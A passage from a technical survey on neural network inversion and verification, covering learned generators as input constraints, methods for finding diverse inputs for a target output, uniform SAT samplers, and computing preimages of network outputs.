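|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Encoding head, 32 dimensions | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding head, 392 dimensions | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

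Of the three decoders, the ResNet18 one drew the most realistic faces by a standard score, but the solver proved nothing with it. The small decoder led to 39 counterexamples, and the 32-dimensional encoding head led to one. The classifier and the queries were the same, so this difference comes from the learned constraints.

A counterexample in this design is a latent code, and the picture decoded from it may not fool the classifier. The decoded picture did so for only 34% of the codes for faces, 85% for traffic signs and 70% for clothing. A short gradient search starting from the code raised these figures to 100%, 92% and 96%.

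A proof covers every image whose code lies on the line, including images the decoder can't generate. But a line covers very little of the latent space. Hanspal and Lomuscio also tried boxes that extend by ε around an image's code in every latent dimension. The largest ε they could verify was 0.01, and at that size verification succeeded for fewer than 10% of the queries.

They discuss the objection that, in their design, the network under test helps define the inputs used to test it. They answer that the first layers and the encoding head can be regarded as a separate encoder, as in the older design. They add that if the features ignore some variation, the label can't depend on it either. This is right for queries about whether a label stays the same, but it is less reassuring for a designer looking for an input to build, who needs C to reflect the world and not only the features the network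 uses.

### A second network as a condition

A learned network can also enter the query as a test that x must pass. Xie and colleagues call this a specification network. In their example, f drives a car, g detects stop signs, and the query is:

Is there an image x with g(x) = "yes" and f(x) ≠ "decelerate"?

The solver can still vary every pixel of x, and it receives the formulas of both networks, which both take x as input. The network g can be an autoencoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it. Autoencoders usually rebuild unfamiliar images badly, so to keep x close to the training data, the query can require that each pixel of g(x) be within ε of the same pixel of x.

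Xie and colleagues had to extend the input language of the solver Marabou to run such queries. The field's standard query language could refer to only one network at a time, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among its main weaknesses. Roy and colleagues' new version of the standard language allows several networks in one query.

They tested 2,200 queries on small classifiers of digits and traffic signs, with at most three hidden layers of 35 units. All but one finished within 30 minutes. When they asked for images that a digit classifier labels with low confidence, the solver returned noise, and they found no result that looked close to the dataset. The examples they show with the autoencoder condition look much more like digits.

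In another group of queries, g recognized a single class, and the solver looked for an image that g accepted but f assigned to another class. For traffic signs, the solver proved that no such image exists, which Xie and colleagues think is due to the low resolution of 16 × 16 pixels. For digits, it found such an image in every query that finished.

When f and g disagree, either network may be wrong. Because g is also a classifier, and classifiers accept images of static, the solver may have found an image that g should have rejected. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid shared errors. If both networks still miss snow-covered signs, for example, the proof succeeds without testing those signs.

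Cheng and colleagues used a learned network as an input condition in 2020, before Xie and colleagues introduced the framework they believed was the first of its kind. Cheng's network, called a characterizer, is small and detects whether the road bends to the right. Its input is the values of a late layer of the driving network, not the pixels. The solver can therefore leave out the earlier layers and search for values of that late layer that make the characterizer output "yes" and the steering dangerous.

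Many combinations of late-layer values correspond to no real image. Cheng and colleagues excluded most of these by limiting each unit to the range of values it took on the training images. Sometimes they also limited the differences between neighboring units. The proof then holds only for images that produce values within these limits, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when an image produces values outside them.

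On these terms, they proved that Audi's network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight ahead on such roads, and suspected a limitation of the network itself. For some conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the characterizer did little better than chance. They think the late layers had already discarded this information because the network didn't need it to steer. They also note that an imperfect characterizer weakens the proof. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend that the characterizer misses, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ.

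### Measuring how typical an input is

A VAE or GAN can draw images but offers no simple way to ask for, say, the most typical 1% of them. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, used a flow, an invertible generator that pairs every image with exactly one code. For a flow, the density of an image x = G(z) is

p(x) = q(z) / |det J(z)|

where q is the density of the codes and |det J(z)| is the factor by which G stretches volume near z. They built G from layers for which this factor is the same everywhere. One kind of layer splits its input into two parts, u and v, and returns u and v + m(u), where m is a ReLU network. Subtracting m(u) undoes the step, and the volume doesn't change.

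With a constant factor, x has a high density exactly when z does. Abu Zaid and colleagues draw z from a Laplace distribution, whose density depends only on the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The most typical 1% of images are then the ones whose codes satisfy

|z1| + |z2| + … + |zn| ≤ r

with r chosen so that 1% of random codes meet the condition. This takes only linear constraints, and G itself is piecewise linear, so an ordinary SMT solver can handle the query.

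They trained a flow for each digit on 10 × 10 images and used Marabou to find images that a classifier labels 7 or 8 with low confidence. When every image was admissible, Marabou returned noise. When they limited the admissible set C to the most typical 1% of 7s or 8s, it returned images that resemble those digits.

A flow's code has as many entries as the image, so the solver has just as many inputs to search. In a timing test, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a proof that ERAN, a less precise tool, completed in 20 milliseconds. ERAN passes a whole set of codes through the network at once and can't return counterexamples. If the flow is accurate, the proofs also leave out 99% of real digits, because they cover only the most typical 1%. The timing test used only part of that 1%.

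### Training a generator to follow written rules

Learned constraints would be more useful if they could also include rules that people can write down, such as the fixed number of grains that Korneev and colleagues' GAN did not reliably draw. *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks* (Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues, 2020) showed how to add such a rule to a GAN's training.

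Their generator outputs a probability θ for each yes-or-no feature of the object. During training, it pays a penalty of

−log P(the rule holds)

in addition to the usual GAN objective. If the rule is that exactly one of two cells must be solid, then P = θ1(1 − θ2) + (1 − θ1)θ2. With θ1 = 0.9 and θ2 = 0.2, P is 0.74, and training can raise it by moving θ1 toward 1 and θ2 toward 0. For a longer rule, the sum can have exponentially many terms, so a program first compiles it into a compact circuit that reuses shared parts. The circuit is needed only in training, and drawing an object afterward takes no longer than with an ordinary GAN.

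Di Liello and colleagues tested this on levels for the video game Super Mario Bros. With a rule describing how the tiles of a pipe must fit together, the share of valid levels rose from 47.6% to 83.2%. A generator can also satisfy this rule by drawing no pipes. To discourage that, they added the penalty only after 5,000 rounds of training and limited its weight, but the average number of pipe tiles per level still fell from 7.8 to 6.4.

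Another rule was that a player must be able to get from the left edge to the right. As with connected grains, a formula listing every possible path would be far too large, so they trained another network to predict which tiles a player can reach and applied the penalty to its predictions. The share of playable levels rose from 9.8% to 71.6% for one training level and from 13.0% to 62.3% for another. An evolutionary search over the latent codes of an ordinary GAN did about as well, with 65.9% and 64.2%, but took about 22 minutes per level instead of 40 milliseconds.

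Di Liello and colleagues gave a generator an extra yes-or-no input for each rule and trained it so that the rule holds exactly when its input is "yes". The user can switch rules on and off after training.

Generators can take declarative constraints, but their outputs don't always satisfy them. Depending on the rule, 17% to 38% of the levels were invalid. This matters little to a user who can check each level and discard the invalid ones, which Di Liello and colleagues advise always doing in safety-critical work. A solver could enforce the rule strictly. The general formulation of Toledo and colleagues allows written conditions on G(z), so the solver accepts a code only if the resulting object satisfies them, but their experiments did not use this option.

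### What a learned constraint does to the answers

Toledo and colleagues explain that a found input is trustworthy only if every input the model produces could really occur. They also explain that proving no input exists requires a model that can produce every input that could really occur. A learned generator usually meets neither condition.

In the running example, suppose that the two components of a real input add up to 1, but the training data contained few extreme cases, so the generator learned G(z) = (0.3 + 0.4z, 0.7 − 0.4z). The components it produces never differ by more than 0.4. A solver will correctly prove that no code z gives y = 0.6, even though the real input (0.8, 0.2) gives that output.

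Now suppose that real inputs range only from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.3), and that the generator G is accurate except for a few codes, where it produces (0.7, 0.1). No real input gives y = 0.6, so a complete solver asked for that output will return (0.7, 0.1). Errors in G can therefore lead a search to a wrong answer, just as errors in a surrogate can.

A generator that produces too wide a range of images also makes proofs harder. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) studies controllers that act on camera images, for tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. A common approach is to train a GAN that generates the camera's view from the system's state and a latent code. The code added noise to parts of the background that don't matter for control, and the verifier had to account for all of it. The paper compares this with a generator that has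 no latent code and produces one image per state. The images from this second generator differed less from the real camera's, with an error 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. The same verification tool computed sets of reachable states that were 2 to 637 times larger for the GAN. Without the code, though, proofs don't cover variations such as changes in lighting unless the state describes them.

People who use learned constraints accept that a guarantee is only as good as the network in the specification. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this an obvious limitation but argues that either answer is informative. A counterexample may reveal inputs on which the generator needs more training data, and a proof shows that the network being verified is reliable on a large class of inputs. Hanspal and Lomuscio add that a set of latent codes contains infinitely many variations,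 so testing could not cover them all.

This argument is convincing for debugging, because a person can look at a counterexample and judge whether it is realistic. A proof gives them no example to inspect, and "a large class" of inputs may still leave out the ones that matter. Hanspal and Lomuscio partly checked this by rendering objects in intermediate poses and measuring how far their codes lay from the line that was supposed to contain them. The distances were mostly small compared with those for an untrained latent space, but the proof does not cover an image whose code lies even slightly off the line.

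### Diffusion and vision-language models, 2024 to 2026

Generators for verification are still very small. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025), the generator produces 8 × 16 grayscale driving scenes from the car's state and a code of ten numbers. To reduce the computation needed for verification, the researchers replaced the original GAN with a simpler network trained to imitate it. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) joins a decoder to a driving controller and passes the combined network to a verifier such as α,β-CROWN.

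Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps, produce far better images than GANs. But each step runs a network, so a solver has to analyze many networks in a row. *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) verified diffusion models that generate planned routes. The verification required shorter routes than for GANs, few diffusion steps, and a variant that is random only at the start. It still took considerably longer than with GANs, and it was harder to find boxes of latent codes whose routes all met the requirements.

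Larger diffusion models are practical if the user gives up on proofs. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) uses the gradient search of 1986, with a much better image prior, to look for realistic scenes in which a car's mapping network fails. The search starts from the latent code of a real driving scene and moves to nearby codes, while a second input keeps the road layout fixed. It also uses a penalty based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to favor plausible changes such as shadows and road texture.

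CLIP also lets people state conditions in words. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses it to check rules such as "if the network predicts this class, then one named concept is more strongly present than another". For a ResNet18 classifier, the paper reduces such rules to linear constraints that a solver can check. But C is a box of values in the network's internal embedding of an image, so the solver may return values that no photograph would produce.

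## Finding several different inputs for one output

The first input a solver finds may satisfy C and still be useless. For example, a designer may reject a recipe because one ingredient is hard to buy, if nobody thought to include availability in C. Narodytska's 2018 definition mentioned asking for several different inputs, but did not specify how to measure the difference between them.

In the basic method, the solver finds an admissible input, the user adds a constraint that forbids it, and the solver runs again. This repeats until the user has enough inputs or the solver proves that there are no more.

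The added constraint must exclude more than the exact point the solver returned. In the running example, y = |x1 − x2| with a target of 0.6, suppose the solver returns (0.8, 0.2). Forbidding only that point doesn't help, because (0.8000001, 0.2000001) also gives 0.6. The loop could run forever near the first answer and never reach the second segment of solutions.

With black-and-white images the loop must end eventually, but the solver can still return near-copies of images it has already found. Forbidding one image takes a single clause, "at least one pixel is different", which the solver can satisfy by flipping one pixel in a corner. A 10 × 10 image has 79,375,495 neighbors that differ from it in one to five pixels. If most of them keep the label, the solver could return tens of millions of them before it finds a substantially different image.

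### Forbidding a ball or an activation pattern

One repair is to forbid a ball around each earlier solution. Before searching for the next input x, the user requires

d(x, xⁱ) ≥ r for every earlier solution xⁱ

where d is the diversity measure and r is the smallest difference that counts. For black-and-white images, d can be the number of pixels that differ. The constraint is then a counting rule like the one for a BNN unit, with one condition per pixel.

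For real-valued inputs, linear solvers work best with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the new input and an old one. Each absolute difference needs a binary variable to indicate whether the new value lies above or below the old one, so the query grows with every solution found.

A complete solver can end the loop by proving that every point in the preimage lies within r of an input already found. Suppose that r is 0.3 in Euclidean distance and that the solver returns the four ends of the two segments. Each segment is 0.57 long, so every point on it lies within 0.29 of an end. The fifth run therefore has no solution, which proves that every admissible input for y = 0.6 lies within 0.3 of one of those four.

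The other repair is to forbid the activation pattern. At (0.8, 0.2), h1 is on and h2 is off, so d1 = 1 and d2 = 0 in the mixed-integer encoding. The user adds

(1 − d1) + d2 ≥ 1

which requires at least one unit to change its state. The whole first segment has the forbidden pattern, so the solver must move to the other segment. After the user forbids that pattern too, the third run proves that no other pattern produces 0.6. Planet's conflict clauses have the same form, but they exclude patterns that fail.

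Forbidding a pattern takes one short constraint and no new variables. But patterns depend on how the network is built, so nearly identical inputs can have different patterns. For example, adding a third unit, ReLU(x1 − 0.8), with an output weight of zero doesn't change the function the network computes, but it gives (0.79, 0.19) and (0.81, 0.21) different patterns. In a network with thousands of units, a tiny change in the input often switches some unit, so this method too can produce near-copies. It can also miss substantially different inputs because they may share a pattern, as (0.6, 0) and (1, 0.4) do in the original network.

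### Searching for the farthest solution

If r is too small, the answers are near-copies, and if it is too large, there are none. The user can avoid choosing r by asking for the solution that is farthest from its nearest predecessor:

maximize the smallest d(x, xⁱ), subject to F(x) = y* and x in C

Suppose that the only earlier solution is (0.6, 0). The points on its own segment are (t + 0.6, t), at a Euclidean distance of √(2t²). The largest value is 0.57, at (1, 0.4). The points on the other segment are (t, t + 0.6), and their distance is

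√((t − 0.6)² + (t + 0.6)²) = √(2t² + 0.72)

This grows from 0.85 at t = 0 to 1.02 at t = 0.4, so the farthest solution is (0.4, 1).

With the Manhattan distance, every point on the other segment is 1.2 away, so the solver may return any of them. The distance also depends on the inputs' units. If one input is in kilograms and another in grams, the one in grams will dominate the distance unless the user rescales them.

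Maximizing the distance also takes more work than finding one input at least r away, because the solver has to prove that no other valid input is farther away. If it runs out of time, the best input found so far is still a valid answer.

### One at a time or all together

Choosing inputs one at a time, each as far as possible from those already chosen, makes the result depend on the first one. If the first is (0.8, 0.2), the middle of its segment, the next two might be (0.4, 1) and then (0, 0.6). Any fourth solution is then at most 0.28 from one of these three, whereas the four ends of the segments are all at least 0.57 apart.

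If the solver finds the true maximum each time, the one-at-a-time method never does worse than this factor of two. Suppose there are k solutions that are all at least D apart. Each earlier choice can be closer than D/2 to at most one of them, because two solutions that close to the same point would be less than D apart. With fewer than k earlier choices, at least one of the k solutions is therefore at least D/2 from every earlier choice, and the next choice must be at least as far away.

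To find all k inputs at once, the query must contain k copies of the network and a distance constraint for every pair of inputs. If the network has n ReLUs, the solver then has kn units to fix as on or off. The same set of inputs also appears in k! different orders, unless the user adds a rule such as sorting them by x1.

Gradient methods can choose k inputs together more cheaply, since they only need to add a reward for diversity to the quantity they optimize. DiCE, a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, uses the determinant of a table of similarities between the inputs. For two inputs with similarity s, the determinant is

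1 × 1 − s × s = 1 − s²

It is 0 if they are identical (s = 1) and approaches 1 as they become less similar. With any number of inputs, one exact duplicate makes it 0.

### Different advice for one loan applicant

Much of the practical work on diverse solutions, including DiCE, comes from research on counterfactual explanations. If a model rejects someone's loan application, a counterfactual explanation is a similar set of personal data that the model would have accepted. Finding one is an invertibility query in which S is the favorable decision and x must also be close to the person's real data.

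Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, answered such queries with an SMT solver. The solver checks whether a counterfactual exists within distance δ, and each result halves the range that could contain the distance to the nearest one. About ten checks find that distance to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the solver reports that there is no counterfactual within δ, it has proved that none exists there.

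Karimi and colleagues add plausibility constraints to C. Each value must have the right type and lie within the range seen in the data, some features (such as race) may not change, and others (such as age) may only increase. For a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) trained on US census data, 13% to 84% of the nearest counterfactuals changed the person's age, depending on the distance measure. When they prohibited age changes for those people, the nearest counterfactual was on average 9% to 100% farther away.

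To get several suggestions, they ran the solver again with a diversity clause. Their example is a borrower whom a logistic regression model expects to default on a loan:

| | Latest bill | Latest payment | University degree | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual data | $370 | $40 | Some | Yes |
| Suggestion 1 | $368 | $1,448 | Some | No |
| Suggestion 2 | $0 | $1,241 | Some | No |
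| Suggestion 3 | $0 | $390 | Graduate | No |

These suggestions differ in useful ways, since the borrower could pay off more debt, spend less, or document a degree. But the example clause only requires each new suggestion to differ from every earlier one in at least one feature. Because every run looks for the nearest counterfactual, one would expect the next answer to differ from the last by only a few dollars. The table shows only three of the solver's suggestions, so some of their variety may come from how they were selected.

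In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020) replaced this clause with one that excludes a ball of radius r around each earlier counterfactual. The choice of r controls a trade-off between variety and closeness to the user's input. Suppose a user in the running example is at (0.5, 0.3) and wants y = 0.6. The nearest solution is (0.7, 0.1). With r = 0.3, the next one is about (0.91, 0.31), on the same segment. With r = 0.5, it is (0.1, 0.7), on the other segment, which is a different kind of answer but twice as far from the user as the first.

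Mohammadi and colleagues also replaced the SMT solver with a mixed-integer one. They reported that the SMT approach might never finish even on a network of 20 units. On networks with two hidden layers of ten units each, their method was much faster than the SMT solver and faster than DiCE. DiCE scaled better to larger networks, where the mixed-integer solver sometimes failed because of rounding problems.

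They measured diversity by the average distance between pairs of counterfactuals, the measure DiCE's developers proposed. With six counterfactuals per person, the two methods reached similar averages, but the solver's counterfactuals were much closer to the person's real data. As the number of counterfactuals grew, the average still increased even though only part of DiCE's set stayed diverse and the rest became near-copies.

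The running example shows why an average can hide duplicates. Suppose the user wants five solutions with the largest average distance between them. As one point slides along its segment, the sum of its distances to the others is largest at one end. All five points therefore end up on the four ends of the segments, and at least two of them coincide. The smallest pairwise distance is a safer measure, because one duplicate reduces it to zero.

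### Several designs, ranked by robustness

In engineering design, people have usually found several candidates by starting a gradient search from many random points. *Mixed Integer Neural Inverse Design* (Ansari, Seidel and Babaei, 2021) compares this method with a mixed-integer solver that minimizes the distance between the surrogate's output and the target. The paper encodes each ReLU with the same kind of constraints that verification tools use.

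One task was to find ink ratios that reproduce 901 shades of gray, each described by 31 numbers. With 4 inks, gradient search from 50 random starts did almost as well as the solver. With 44 inks, it missed many targets badly, while the solver still found the best possible answer for all 901. The solver took 840 seconds per shade on a cluster of processors, compared with 99 seconds for gradient search on a graphics card. Starting gradient search from a guess based on knowledge of the inks made it much more accurate, though still less so than the solver.

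In another task, a flexible snake-like robot with 40 adjustable edges had to reach a point without touching an obstacle. The solver reached all 1,000 target points exactly, as predicted by the surrogate, in 9.2 seconds each. Gradient search took 84.5 seconds and left a small error. It also needed hand-tuned weights for avoiding the obstacle and keeping the robot's shape smooth, while the solver treated both as strict constraints.

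Solvers can also handle inputs that come only in steps. For a tiny sphere with four shells, Ansari and colleagues allowed only shell thicknesses that were multiples of 10 nanometers. Solving for these thicknesses directly gave an average error of 19.5, compared with 30.3 when they ignored the steps and then rounded the result.

Their use of several solutions was to choose the one that best tolerates manufacturing errors. They first used gradient search to find a number of designs for a surface covered in microscopic cylinders, described by eight measurements. For each design x̂, they then solved

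maximize ‖F(x) − y*‖₁, subject to |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ 0.001 for every i

The answer is the worst performance that the surrogate predicts when every measurement can be off by up to 0.001. Computing it took about 64 seconds per design, after 3.6 hours of preparation. For one target, all the designs were about equally accurate, but one was far more robust than the rest. The method did not require the designs to differ, so their variety came only from the random starts.

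The solver's guarantees apply to the surrogate, not the real object, and they are practical only for modest networks. Above about four layers of 150 units, Ansari and colleagues could no longer require the solver to find the best possible answer. Solving several copies of a network together also takes time. To choose the best two of 44 inks for a painting, they solved six copies, one for each sampled color, in 83 minutes. After they fixed the two inks, each color took 1.8 seconds.

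### Drawing solutions at random

Another way to get variety is to draw solutions at random, with an equal chance for each. Giving the solver a different random seed for each run does not achieve this. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) note in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* that random seeding can produce highly skewed results. Their algorithm, UniGen, uses random parity constraints to divide the solutions into small cells of roughly equal size.

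A parity constraint requires the number of true variables in a chosen subset to be even, or to be odd. UniGen flips a coin for each variable to decide whether to include it in the subset, and another to choose between even and odd. Any two solutions differ in at least one variable, which is included with probability one half, so there is a one-half probability that both solutions satisfy the constraint or both violate it. Each constraint roughly halves the set of solutions, and m constraints divide it into 2^m cells.

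If at least two of three pixels must be on, the solutions are 110, 101, 011 and 111. Requiring an even number of the first two pixels to be on keeps 110 and 111, which is half of the solutions. Requiring an even number of all three to be on keeps 110, 101 and 011, and leaves 111 in a cell by itself. Because cells can be uneven, always accepting one solution from the chosen cell would favor solutions in small cells.

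UniGen deals with this as follows:

1. If there are only a few solutions in total, UniGen lists them all and picks one at random.
2. Otherwise, it estimates how many there are, and from this works out how many parity constraints to add.
3. It draws random constraints and asks a SAT solver to list the solutions in the resulting cell.
4. If the number of solutions in the cell is within set limits, it picks one at random. If not, it draws new constraints and tries again, and after a few failures it may return nothing.

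The guarantee is that, if there are R solutions, each is returned with a probability between 1/((1 + ε)R) and (1 + ε)/R. The proof requires ε to be greater than 1.71, so one solution can be about seven times as likely as another. Chakraborty and colleagues call this "almost uniform". The weaker "near-uniform" guarantee only ensures that each solution's probability is at least a fixed fraction of 1/R. *A Scalable and Nearly Uniform Generator of SAT Witnesses* (2013) describes UniWit, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers that offers this weaker guarantee.

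Long parity constraints are hard for SAT solvers, and a constraint drawn from all the variables contains half of them on average. UniGen can instead draw from a smaller set whose values determine all the other variables. In network inversion, the input pixels are such a set if the formula defines every helper variable exactly. For a network with 100 input pixels and a formula with 60,000 variables, each constraint contains about 50 variables instead of 30,000.

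### Samplers with a proof and samplers that passed a test

CMSGen is faster than UniGen but has no such proof. In *Designing Samplers is Easy*, Golia, Soos and colleagues (2021) built it by adjusting the settings of an existing SAT solver. CMSGen repeatedly picks a variable at random, sets it to true or false by coin flip, and fills in whatever values follow. When it reaches a contradiction, it learns a clause and backtracks, and it restarts after every 100 contradictions.

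This can go wrong even with "p or q", which has three solutions. If the sampler sets p first, it makes p false half the time, and q must then be true. If p is true, q can be either. Averaged over which variable comes first, the two solutions with one true variable each have a probability of 3/8, while the solution with both true has a probability of 1/4. In a formula made of 20 separate pairs like this, the most likely solutions are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely as the least likely one. Learning and restarting don't help, because no contradictions arise.

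Golia and colleagues acknowledge such cases and don't claim that CMSGen is always uniform. They tested it with a program called Barbarik, which takes one solution from CMSGen and one from a trusted uniform sampler, then builds a new formula whose solutions each correspond to one of the two. Barbarik then checks whether CMSGen's samples from the new formula are split about evenly between them. CMSGen passed on all 50 benchmark formulas. A pass is meaningful only if CMSGen behaves on the new formula as it does on the original, which Barbarik has to assume.

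Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues later ran five statistical tests on seven samplers in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025). On formulas from real applications, CMSGen failed all five tests, and only UniGen3, a newer version of UniGen, passed them all. One test counts how often the same solution comes up twice. They chose the number of draws so that a uniform sampler would produce about 10 repeated pairs per formula. UniGen3 averaged 10.2. CMSGen averaged 77,232, mostly because of a few extreme formulas, and its median was 32.

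A proof of uniformity isn't sufficient either, because it covers the algorithm and not the program that implements it. The sampler SPUR has such a proof but failed four of the five tests. Zeyen and colleagues point out that Barbarik has used SPUR as its trusted sampler.

### One hundred inputs that a network reads as a 2

In *Network Inversion of Binarised Neural Nets*, Suhail, Chakraborty and Sethi (2024) used CMSGen to invert a binarised neural network that classifies digits. The network had 100 inputs for a 10 × 10 image, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs, and was about 75% accurate. The formula encoding it had more than 60,000 variables and more than 100,000 clauses. They set the output variable for the label 2 to true and drew 100 solutions.

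They ran the network on the resulting images, and it labeled every one a 2, as the encoding guarantees. Several of the images looked nothing like a 2 or anything in the training data, which is expected when C contains every possible image.

They also encoded a poorly trained network that had not labeled any 5 × 5 image an 8. The solver proved that no input receives this label. A program could also have tried every input, since 25 black-or-white pixels allow only about 34 million, but 100 pixels allow about 10³⁰, which is too many to try.

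Suhail and colleagues state that sampling solutions uniformly or almost uniformly "guarantees diverse input generation". Their sampler has not been proven uniform, but the claim would be doubtful even with a perfectly uniform sampler.

This is nearly true when difference is measured in pixels. Two random black-and-white images of 100 pixels differ in 50 pixels on average, and among 100 such images, usually no pair differs in fewer than 30. If a label covers a sizable share of all images, random images with that label should differ by similar amounts.

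But a person would see 100 pictures of static. Suppose, for illustration, that the network assigns a tenth of all 2¹⁰⁰ images to the label 2, and that 2⁶⁰ of them are legible 2s, probably a generous estimate. The chance that even one of 100 uniform samples is legible is about one in a billion. Uniform samples reflect the make-up of the preimage, so when most of the preimage is noise, most of the samples are as well.

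Uniform samples can also miss a small part of the preimage. If C in the running example also requires x2 ≤ 0.604, the first segment is unaffected, but only 1% of the second remains. A set of 100 uniform samples then has a 37% chance of missing the second segment. A search for the solution farthest from (0.8, 0.2) finds that segment on its first attempt.

Maximizing the distance doesn't produce legible digits either. The image farthest from a 2 in pixel distance is the one closest to the 2's photographic negative that still gets the required label. Both methods need a set C that already excludes static. For example, with a generator in front of the network, the user could draw latent codes at random or require them to be far apart.

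### Training a generator to produce varied solutions

For larger networks, two of the same researchers replaced the solver with a generator. In *Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) train it to produce images that a given classifier assigns to a chosen label. Unlike the generators used to define C, this one learns only from the classifier's responses, not from real images, so nothing keeps its output close to the training data.

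A generator trained only to obtain the right label tends to suffer mode collapse, meaning that it produces much the same image every time. Suhail and Sethi counter this in several ways. They don't give the generator the label directly, but a list of random numbers whose largest entry marks the label. They randomly switch off parts of the generator while it works. They also add a penalty equal to the average of

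cos θᵢⱼ

over all pairs of images in a batch, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the features that the classifier computes for images i and j. The penalty is highest when all the features point in the same direction. Like DiCE, this method rewards a whole group of inputs for being different. But because it compares the classifier's own features, it gives no credit for visible differences that the classifier ignores.

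Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024), in *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, add a penalty that pushes the features of different images toward right angles. They applied the method to convolutional classifiers for four standard datasets, including color photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. Over 95% of the generated images received the intended label. The figure is 100% with the SAT encoding, but they say that approach takes too much computation for most large-scale uses. A user of the generator can instead run the classifier and discard any images that receive the wrong label.

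More importantly, a generator, like gradient search, can't prove that no admissible input produces the chosen output. The evidence for diversity is also limited. The papers show sample images, and feature plots in which each class forms two clusters, but they don't measure variety numerically.

The images again looked unlike the training data. *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits* uses a version of this generator to make its confidently classified images, replacing the random list with one that has a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rest. Suhail, Tang and Sethi added a "garbage" class to the classifier, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done, and retrained it on newly generated images of this kind after every pass through the data. They report that a classifier trained this way on digits puts most pictures of clothing in the garbage class, but give no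 percentages.

In another experiment, they added an image prior much like Mahendran and Vedaldi's and a penalty for labels that change when the image changes slightly. The generator then produced images that resembled the training data, though less closely when the classifier was trained on more examples.

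## Bounding the whole set of inputs, 2019 to 2026

A user can't tell from a list of inputs, however varied, whether the points between them also produce the chosen output or whether other such inputs exist elsewhere. Since 2019, researchers have also tried to describe the preimage itself as a union of simple shapes, most commonly boxes and polytopes. Both are bounded, flat-sided regions defined by linear inequalities.

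An exact description of the preimage is usually too large to compute, so most methods approximate it in one of two ways. An over-approximation contains every valid input that produces the target output, but may also contain some that don't. An under-approximation contains only valid inputs that produce the target output, but may leave some out.

In the running example, the inputs with y of at least 0.6 form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, with a total area of 0.16. The smallest box that contains both is the whole square, with an area of 1, so it rules out no inputs. Cutting the square at x1 = 0.5 and drawing one box in each half reduces the total area to 0.32. Shapes with sloping sides fit more tightly. Without the cut, the smallest convex shape around both triangles is a hexagon with an area of 0.64, and with it, the smallest convex shapes are the triangles themselves.

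These methods need a range of outputs as the target. The inputs that give exactly 0.6 form two line segments with no area, so no box or polygon fits inside them. A designer who wants an exact value has to allow a tolerance around it.

### Exact preimages, layer by layer

Write u for x1 − x2, so that the two hidden units receive u and −u. An exact method starts with the condition on the output and undoes one step at a time:

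1. The output condition is h1 + h2 ≥ 0.6.
2. To undo the ReLUs, the method makes one case for each activation pattern. If h1 is on and h2 is off, the first unit's input must be at least 0.6 and the second's at most 0.
3. To undo the first layer, it substitutes u and −u for these inputs, which gives u ≥ 0.6. This is one of the triangles.

The pattern with both units on also remains after the second step, where it requires the two inputs to add up to at least 0.6. Only the third step rules it out, because u and −u always add up to zero. A program that works backward can therefore spend a lot of time on patterns that no input produces. In a deeper network, each remaining piece splits again at the next layer.

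Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, worked backward through the network and simplified the sets along the way using interpolants, formulas that separate two non-overlapping sets and can be simpler than either. In the right half of the square, for example, u ≥ 0.4 holds for every input with y ≥ 0.6 and for no input with y ≤ 0.2. But Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, point out that the running time still grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

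Matoba and Fleuret (2020) computed exact preimages, as Forets and Schilling later did for the parabola network. Zhang and colleagues timed Matoba and Fleuret's method on small networks for two tasks. The method took 53 minutes on average and returned 13 polytopes for a version of the parking network with a single layer of 20 ReLUs. It took 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes for networks with 21 ReLUs that advise aircraft to climb or descend. The parking computation was surprisingly slow, because 20 lines cut a square into at most 211 regions, and a program working forward from the input could check them all quickly.

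### INVPROP: using the target to tighten the bounds

Kotha and colleagues compute over-approximations with a method called INVPROP. It asks how far the preimage extends in a chosen direction c:

minimize c·x, subject to x in C and F(x) in S

With c = (1, 0), for example, the minimum of c·x is the smallest x1 of any valid input. If the minimum for a direction c is m, every valid input satisfies c·x ≥ m, which gives one flat side of the enclosure. Each additional direction gives another side. A value below the true minimum also gives a valid side, but a looser one, so INVPROP only needs a good lower bound.

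It gets this bound by moving the output constraint into the quantity it minimizes. In the running example, the constraint is 0.6 − y ≤ 0. For any multiplier γ ≥ 0, a valid input satisfies

c·x ≥ c·x + γ(0.6 − y)

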